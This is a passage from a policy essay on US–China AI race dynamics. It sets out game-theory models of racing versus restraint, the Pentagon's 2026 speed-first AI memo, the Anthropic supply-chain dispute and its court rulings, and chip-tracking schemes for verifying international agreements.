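A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the more capable one always wins. But if it is too careful, its rival will find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. The most careful it can afford to be is

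safety level = the smaller of 1 and (lead ÷ enmity).

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40 per cent.

The leader stops at a safety level of 0.6 because the follower then has nothing to gain by overtaking. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to 0.3. Winning that way would be worth 0.3 to it on average, the same as letting the leader win, which gives it 0.5 with probability 0.6. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. That would be worth almost 0.5 to it, compared with 0.4 for letting the leader win, so it would lower its safety level and overtake.

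Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead makes room for safety is therefore right in this model, but halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Enmity here means the harm from losing the race as a fraction of the harm from a disaster. A government that thought a disaster ten times as bad as a Chinese victory would have an enmity of 0.1, however much it disliked the Chinese government. If its rival's enmity were also 0.1, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety.

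The most surprising result is about information. The table, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, gives the chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

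The race is safest when neither team knows whether it is ahead. Each then has an even chance of winning, so dropping a precaution might ruin a victory it would have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak risks less by dropping precautions, because it will probably lose otherwise. When both teams can see that they are close, each has to worry that the other will cut corners. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the two are a third apart on average, so the race is often close.

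This result is hard to use. American and Chinese companies release their models and testers publish the scores, so this information can no longer be kept from either government. Armstrong and colleagues also caution that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. They model a single race, in which neither team can watch the other and adjust its speed.

### Racing, pacing or either

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. The two economists, who wrote in September, shortly after Amodei's call for pacing, assume that rivals can watch each other and adjust.

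In the model, two firms choose a development speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. No disaster can occur while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's capability grows.

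Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which firms always go at full speed, with pacing. Firms that pace advance only as fast as the safety threshold once they are level, and a firm that is ahead may wait for its rival to catch up. Either pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by departing from it alone.

Which patterns are equilibria depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed development raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. In the simplest version the disaster risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. Pacing is then an equilibrium when the risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is one when the risk is no more than (1 − g)α. If α is 20 per cent a year and β is 10 per cent, the regions are:

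| Which behaviour is an equilibrium | Yearly disaster risk if safety advances at half of full speed | Yearly disaster risk if safety advances at 80% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing | Below 5% | Below 2% |
| Racing and pacing | 5% to 10% | 2% to 4% |
| Only pacing | Above 10% | Above 4% |

The limits match the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down. With safety advancing at half speed, two racing firms each increase their profits by 10 per cent a year, and two pacing firms by 5 per cent. If the yearly risk of disaster is below 5 per cent, the extra growth is worth the risk for both. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 10 points of growth, because its rival's progress still hurts it, so a leading firm would do this only if the yearly risk were above 10 per cent.

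Between the limits, the firms face another stag hunt. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that is slightly ahead slows until its rival catches up and then races again. If the rival never slows, the firm earns about 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing the whole time. That small loss is enough to make a firm that cares only about profit keep racing.

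Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because it lets pacing firms move faster, so they give up less. This holds even though safer speed also makes racing more attractive. Patience also helps sustain pacing if the risk grows with distance above the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers that come late in a race.

Firms that are already far above the threshold would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, and they would be in danger the whole time. Beyond a certain distance, they do better to keep racing. If AI capabilities are now advancing faster than safety research, a slowdown will be harder to start next year than this year.

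The players in this model are firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The idea that a shared danger can support either racing or restraint applies well to governments, but the profit figures don't, because a government would lose far more than profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that counting wider harm would make pacing easier.

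Governments may also care more than firms do about being ahead. In the model, that means raising β towards α, so that one side's gain is almost entirely the other's loss. If β were 19 per cent instead of 10, the half-speed limits would be 0.5 and 10 per cent. Racing would remain an equilibrium over the same range as before, but pacing would also be an equilibrium at almost any level of risk, because two countries that race equally fast gain hardly anything on each other. Restraint is therefore still possible in this model under intense rivalry, but the outcome depends heavily on what each side expects of the other.

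A less encouraging difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms see each other's progress as it happens, which governments can't do. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safer, but their teams can respond to what they learn only by cutting corners, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to check that the other is still holding back.

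### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues model governments directly, in response to critics who accept that a moratorium on superintelligence might be good for everyone but say that no country would ever find it in its own interest. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The loser gets a share of the benefits, or nothing if the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe each state loses C, which may be much greater than 1.

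For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of a catastrophe, if a safe win is worth 1 | What each state should do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause if the other pauses, race if it races |
| Above 8.9 | Pause, whatever the other does |

These are the same three games as in the earlier payoff table. The limits fall when the prize is less one-sided or the outcome less certain. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the benefits, the limits are 0.8 and 5.9. If the race is winner-takes-all but the technical uncertainty is twice as great, they are 0.8 and 2.2. A government that is unsure whether superintelligence is within reach has less reason to take risks to get there first.

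The result is more worrying when the states are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, and the race is again winner-takes-all with little uncertainty. If the loss from a catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause even if its rival races, and the rival should race even though the leader has paused. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". American supporters of the race argument fear something close to this, that the United States will stop out of caution and China will use the pause to overtake it.

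The model may overstate the benefits of pausing. In it, a state that pauses still wins about 18 per cent of the time against an equally capable rival that races. If both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with no risk. Pausing in the model is therefore more like slow, perfectly safe development than a moratorium. A state that stopped development would have no chance of winning while its rival continued, and nobody knows how to make superintelligence perfectly safe.

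Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. In the paper's model, restraint is in a country's interest if the potential catastrophe is bad enough, which answers critics who say it never could be. Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, but they think governments increasingly fear a loss of control. Much of their evidence for that fear, such as open letters, opinion polls and the first international AI safety summit, comes from 2023 and 2024. Since then the White House has made winning the race its stated policy.

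### What the models leave out

Each of these models treats a country or a company as a single decision-maker, but governments contain people who benefit from a race even when the country does not. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American party has to win a presidential election every four years, which favours short-term decisions. Jervis observed that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex wants arms for its own reasons. A small domestic reward can undo restraint. If leaders gained 2 points at home from being seen to race, the last column of the payoff table would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. A side that raced alone would gain 4, more than the 3 from mutual restraint, and a side in a mutual race would lose 2, less than the 3 it would lose by holding back alone.

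The number of players also matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 1 and teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals', the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent with two teams to 80 per cent with five. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and warn that the least cautious developer may decide what happens to everyone. Roussel and colleagues justify using only two players by arguing that few countries have the computing power and talent. That assumption is reasonable for frontier models, but not for military drones, which Iran, Russia and Ukraine all make in large numbers.

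The models also assume that governments understand each other's motives. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had any cause to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was a sign of guilt. A government that assumes its rival knows it is peaceful will mistake every defensive reaction for proof of hostility. But Jervis also described the opposite mistake. In the 1930s British leaders believed that needless suspicion had helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. A government can understand the security dilemma and still not know whether its rival is aggressive or defensive.

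Finally, the two governments may disagree about the danger. Suppose Washington expects both countries to lose 3 whenever anyone races, and Beijing expects them to lose only 1. By its own estimate, Beijing is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. Washington believes mutual restraint would be the best outcome, but if it knows that Beijing will race, it does better to race as well. The result is the same if Beijing is the more worried government. More trust would not solve this, because the less worried government would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back. It would hold back only if it came to see the risk as greater.

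## How the argument changes decisions to deploy

Once an institution accepts that delay is more dangerous than haste, officials who used to have to show that a system was ready may instead have to explain why it isn't in use yet. The clearest American example is a six-page memorandum on AI strategy that Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon.

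Hegseth describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". He doesn't name China, and refers only to adversaries whom the United States already leads. He gives no evidence of how fast those adversaries are moving, unless it is in the classified annexes.

Hegseth's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is premise 3. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its makers and users intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word, and he may have meant only that offices needn't agree on every detail before they act. Either way, he applies the claim to every system, so the same rule covers a model that drafts supply requests and a model that ranks targets.

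### Five orders

Five orders in the memo turn this judgement into incentives for particular people.

| Order | Who gains a reason to hurry | Check that weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Report deployment speed every month | Leaders of the seven main AI projects | Their freedom to say that a system isn't ready |
| Put new commercial models into use within 30 days of public release | AI companies and the Pentagon's AI office | Time for the Pentagon's own tests |
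| Set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not found in statute | Anyone whose project is waiting for approval | Internal safety and security policies |
| Treat testing and certification as possible "blockers" | Testers and certifiers | Their independence from project leaders |
| Put "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract | Companies that want Pentagon business | A supplier's power to rule out dangerous uses |

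The seven projects range from office software to Agent Network, which is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project leader had six months to give a first demonstration. Leaders have a reason not to look for faults, because they will have to report the delay if they stop for a month to investigate one, and a fault that nobody looks for goes unreported.

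Abou-Elias and Hartung object in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the Pentagon now measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. He said these would largely decide future funding. But he asked for no count of errors, and heavy use is poor evidence of quality when people are pressured to use a system. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who won't see staff unless they have run their work through AI at least once, partly to make them learn.

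Hegseth has a good reason to want new models quickly, since commercial AI improves every few months and soldiers shouldn't have to use models that are years old. But he made speed of delivery a main criterion for choosing suppliers, so a company that wants more time to test a model with its military users may lose the contract. With an American lead of roughly four to eight months, the Pentagon could test each new model for three months and still field a better one than any Chinese company had released. The two months it saves by hurrying matter most in cyber defence, where a new model can find flaws before an enemy does.

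Hegseth also has a case against slow approvals, because a tested system can't protect anyone while it waits for approval. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reports that Hegseth now regards delays in testing, contracting and security approval as "operational risks". His Barrier Removal Board can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons, but it can waive the many Pentagon safety rules that are only the department's own policies. A tester who refuses approval knows that the project's leader can appeal to this board, whose job is to remove obstacles. Hegseth created no equivalent board for people who think an approval came too soon.

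Independent testers are valuable partly because a weapon's buyer and seller both want to believe it works. Abou-Elias and Hartung recall that the Pentagon and its contractors claimed one laser-guided bomb was enough for one target in the 1991 Gulf War. Congressional auditors found that the coalition had used an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed.

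In autumn 2026 Hegseth extended the approach to weapons that shoot down drones. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* sets out the new rules. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and anyone who refuses a request must send written reasons to the joint task force that coordinates this work. If an official does nothing for 30 days, the applicant reports this to Hegseth's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days. Hegseth issued a corrected version in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

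Such rules suit defences against drones, because waiting leaves bases exposed and the targets have no one aboard. Hegseth also did not change the rules on when forces may fire, and interim approvals still require tests that show a low or manageable risk. But officials must justify a refusal in writing and apparently need not justify an approval, so a nervous official will find it safer to approve.

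The Pentagon hasn't relaxed every safeguard. Under rules that took effect on 8 September, its developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and review and test it much as they would human-written code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also approve any change an AI makes to functions that affect safety or security.

### What is in use

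By September the armed forces were using several companies' models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that users of the targeting software Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, "way faster" than both. Michael was defending his decision to drop Anthropic, so he had a reason to praise its replacements. His better argument for using several suppliers was that a military with only one is stuck if that company falls behind.

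GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its three million staff, has been less impressive. One official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems, where they couldn't build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. Access seems to vary, since a Pentagon team was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents in July. In January Hegseth promised that Grok would be on the platform within the month, but it appears to have arrived at the end of August. Even if a deadline speeds up approval, someone still has to connect the model to old networks.

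The US is also moving quickly to plan autonomous forces. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The next day the Army's acting secretary ordered faster work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance, with fielding by fiscal 2028. A Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing, so the organisation that wanted the weapons would also judge whether they worked.

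### The policy on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, allows them but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon last revised the directive in 2023.

In June 2026 Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to submit a new version, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). The deadline passed in September, and no new version seems to have become public by early December. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, thinks an update makes sense and sees more continuity than change in Trump's order. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, would accept modest changes on that timetable but warned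 that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen."

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours an update, because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition determines which weapons need a senior review.

The directive is a policy, not a law, so Hegseth can change it. A company that agrees to "any lawful use" therefore accepts in advance any lawful change he makes to it. Anthropic wanted a limit that the Pentagon couldn't change on its own.

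### Anthropic's two conditions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil that autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't foreseen, and that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself.

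On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that they would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve national security. At 3.47 p.m. on the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation just over an hour later.

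The Pentagon has a serious argument against letting a supplier control military operations. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either condition. No army could accept having to call a supplier during a battle. Voters also have no way to remove the head of an AI company, as they can a president who misuses a weapon. Joel Thayer of the think tank AFPI, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the related case in Washington, says a company may decline military work. He doesn't think it can become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

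That is a good reason to switch suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do, but a much weaker reason to declare Anthropic a security risk. Anthropic could not monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude or shut the model down, so its "veto" was only a promise in a contract. The Pentagon had accepted both conditions for months, and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force.

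When Hegseth pointed to other suppliers, he was in effect applying the race argument to companies. On this argument, if one company refuses a use, a competitor will supply the model, so the company loses business without preventing the use. The Pentagon has since signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. In his June memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, with narrow waivers.

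### The exceptions to the ban

Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude, until 27 August. Officials later moved the deadline to 2 September and then to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products and remove them by 1 September. This was hard because one company's software often contains another's. Mondaq's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* adds that different offices, sometimes within the same agency, were asking contractors to certify different things by different dates.

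About a month later, the Pentagon told Air Force contractors that they didn't have to remove the products immediately, depending on the court cases. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays New York Times reporting, describes this reversal and a larger exception. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones, kept testing Anthropic's Mythos model. It used Mythos to look for weaknesses in US military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed senior official said giving up Mythos would be like "unilateral disarmament".

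The race argument therefore supported both the demand that led to the ban and the exception to it. Hegseth wanted to stop suppliers from limiting what American forces could do, while the NSA's defenders did not want a dispute with a supplier to leave America weaker than its rivals. The argument gives officials little help in deciding whether to drop a supplier, because it can justify either choice.

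On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, after a removal that took more than seven months. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn of CSET, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such tools "are not just plug and play".

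That delay makes Hegseth's 30-day rule riskier, because hurrying is safer when the Pentagon can quickly remove a faulty model. Hegseth did order designs that let staff swap one component for another, but in this case the Pentagon needed far longer to remove a model than he allows for installing one.

### Two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. They disagreed.

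| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why did Hegseth act? | To punish the company for criticising the government | Because contract talks had failed |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, since nothing suggested it would sabotage its model | Yes, since it could influence the model, whatever its motives |

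In California, Judge Rita Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but she objected to the wider punishment. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". The appeals judges gave more weight to the war with Iran. In April they had refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

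All sides agree that AI models are unpredictable, but they draw opposite conclusions. Anthropic cited this unpredictability as its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeals judges suggested at a hearing in May that it was a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude. Yet the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other models of its kind, and the Pentagon has replaced it with such models.

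The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and defence contracts, while the California ruling against the broader measures also stands, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Such requests rarely succeed, but in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve the odds. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, as it has done before when a panel sided with the executive.

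### China as a reason not to regulate

Companies have also cited competition with China to oppose civilian rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill that September, although his main stated objection was that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

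The dispute then moved to state laws in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but it didn't become law. The American Edge Project, a group with funding from Meta, ran advertisements on the same theme. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry and opposes policies that its backers think would help China gain superiority in AI.

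The argument can also support requests that have little to do with safety rules. In its comments on the White House's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. Anthropic used similar language in March 2025, when it asked the government to "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". Ten months later, Hegseth set up a board to remove such barriers.

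The companies may still be right. Transformer accepts that some people who make the argument believe it and have legitimate concerns, and a company may know better than a legislator which rules would slow it down. The useful question is how long a particular rule would delay a company.

Suppose the American lead is six months. A rule that holds back each finished model for six weeks of tests shortens the lead in released models by six weeks, but only once, because the company can work on its next model in the meantime. A rule that slows development by 10 per cent shortens the lead by about five weeks every year, and would eliminate it in five years if China kept its pace. The testing requirement in SB 1047 was more like the first rule, though opponents also feared that the bill's penalties would discourage developers from releasing open models.

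### The Regulation Sacrifice

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) gives the most developed reply to these campaigns. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He asks whether the sacrifice would make a country safer, leaving aside whether there is a race. He thinks it would only if three assumptions held: that the extra speed brings a lasting lead, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that the lead is worth more to security than the lost oversight.

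He cites the gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, as evidence against a lasting lead. Percentage gaps are misleading, but the estimates of the gap in months also support him. Even a short lead can matter in hacking, however.

Abiri's evidence on innovation is mixed. He reports that some companies find clear rules easier to work with than uncertain liability, and cites research that found environmental regulation generally had little effect on competitiveness. But environmental regulation is only loosely comparable to AI regulation, and a badly designed AI rule could still do real damage.

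Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, would later help small groups make biological weapons, and would eventually lead countries to deploy AI they can't control. But his point about fast imitation weakens this argument. If China can copy an American capability within months, American rules on models may only delay dangerous groups from getting it by a few months.

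Some rules avoid this problem because they work whatever model an attacker uses. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, even if the customer designed them with a Chinese model. Competition with China is no reason to drop such rules, since they don't slow AI development.

### The same pressure in China

Chinese officials face some of the same pressure. In 2018 Xi Jinping called on China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2023 the government published draft rules for AI that generates text and images, then softened them. According to Abiri, the final version dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

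However, the government still required companies to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and make their models respect "core socialist values". Beijing seems to have relaxed the rules that most threatened its companies' growth and kept those that protect the Party. Its reasons are uncertain. Abiri points out that Chinese officials deliberate in private, so outsiders have to infer their motives from public statements and successive drafts.

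There is even less evidence about military purchasing. The Five-Year Plan's order to fast-track unmanned forces probably pushes Chinese officials to hurry too, but the army's published contracts show only what it buys, not which tests it skips. An American company can refuse a government demand and go to court, but a public dispute like Anthropic's would be very unlikely in China, where a 2017 law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work.

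### Whether the belief fulfils itself

The belief in a race fulfils itself only if one government drops a safeguard because it thinks the other is hurrying, and the other notices and responds in kind. Both governments do cite each other. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke President Biden's order on AI safety. He said the order had held American companies back "without asking whether China would do the same". In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others.

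It is harder to show that either government acted for this reason. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's order, and he did so on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model gave Sacks a justification for a decision Trump had already made. China softened its rules in 2023, well before Trump began to deregulate. By then ChatGPT had shown how far ahead American companies were, and Washington had restricted China's access to advanced chips. Beijing may well have been reacting to that lead and those restrictions, more than to any American carelessness about safety.

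There is better evidence that talk of a race weakens people who argue for caution. The Chinese participant in Shanghai who complained about the Action Plan's first line made this point. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives criticised him for it. The head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. If advocates of restraint lose influence in both countries, each government will see fewer signs of restraint in the other.

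Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended such a project for the United States, and in 2026 China promised in its Five-Year Plan to explore general AI. Neither step is evidence that Altman's claim came true, and the success of ChatGPT probably did far more than his warning to interest both governments in the technology.

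## What would make mutual restraint hold

Governments deal with each other year after year, so each can respond to a rival's cheating by going back to racing. That prospect can make restraint the better choice even for governments that care only about their own interests and trust nobody. If they played the racing game only once, a government could do nothabout a rival that broke its promise.

### Detection in place of patience

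In the simplest version of the payoff table, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 5. Suppose the two countries play this game repeatedly, with no fixed end. Each holds back until it sees the other cheat, then races from then on. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a gain next period is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now.

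Holding back for good is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A government that cheats gets 5 in each of the k periods before its rival notices and 1 in every period afterwards, for a discounted total of (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good as cheating when 5 − 4δᵏ ≤ 3, or δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

| Periods before the rival notices | Lowest weight on the next period at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
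| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

Cheating raises a country's payoff by 2 each period until the rival notices, and lowers it by 2 each period from then on. The country benefits overall only if the time before discovery counts for more than all the time after it.

A government can detect violations sooner by buying satellites, sending inspectors and paying informers, though it can't make its rival's leaders more patient. If it cuts the delay in detection from four periods to one, restraint can hold even between governments that care only half as much about the next period as about this one.

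Detection doesn't have to be certain either. If checks have a probability q of exposing a cheat in each period, restraint holds when q is at least (1 − δ)/δ. With a δ of 0.9, a chance of about 11 per cent each period is enough.

Under the rule, though, one false alarm would end restraint for good. Governments could instead agree to race for a few periods after a suspected violation and then return to restraint. Restraint would be more likely to survive a mistake, but the punishment for cheating would be weaker.

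The threat of future racing would also do little to deter a country that expects to win outright before anyone notices. Better drones are unlikely to bring such a victory, but superintelligence might, and rivals could not punish the winner afterward. An agreement on frontier models would therefore need a way to detect a secret project before it finished.

### What an inspector could count

How quickly a government can detect cheating depends largely on whether the other side needs large physical objects to cheat. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

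Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for policing AI agreements. They think inspectors could follow new chips from the few factories that make them to their destinations, but would find it harder to locate existing chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for even after further work.

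Large sites are hard to disguise because their chips give off a lot of heat. The table gives the size of each site in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Proposed ceilings on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The last column shows how long each site would take to reach 10²⁵ operations if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Chips at the site | Power | What shows from above | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
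|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant on a small building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside | 8 years |

A site small enough to pass for a hospital would therefore need most of a year to break this ceiling, which gives informers some time to report it. But these estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and the largest could break the ceiling in three days.

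Autonomy in weapons is much harder to check, because it is software. An inspector could confirm that a drone waits for its pilot to choose a target, and the army could load a different program the next day. Watching the drone in battle would reveal little, because a drone that flies on through jamming may be choosing its own target, following a target its pilot already chose, or receiving the pilot's commands through a fibre-optic cable. Governments could instead limit something visible, such as the number of long-range attack drones, but armies would be less willing to agree because the limit would also restrict piloted drones.

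Factory robots are easy to count, but hardly anyone wants to ban useful civilian machines. Restraint in factory automation would more plausibly mean limiting subsidies, which trade negotiators already argue about.

### What each check would miss

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding rogue data centres. Records would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, but they would miss chips that were sold before tracking began or diverted by smugglers. The L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that American authorities accuse a Singaporean firm of helping to divert restricted Nvidia chips to China. Under a treaty, China would have a reason to help close these gaps, which it doesn't have under American export controls.

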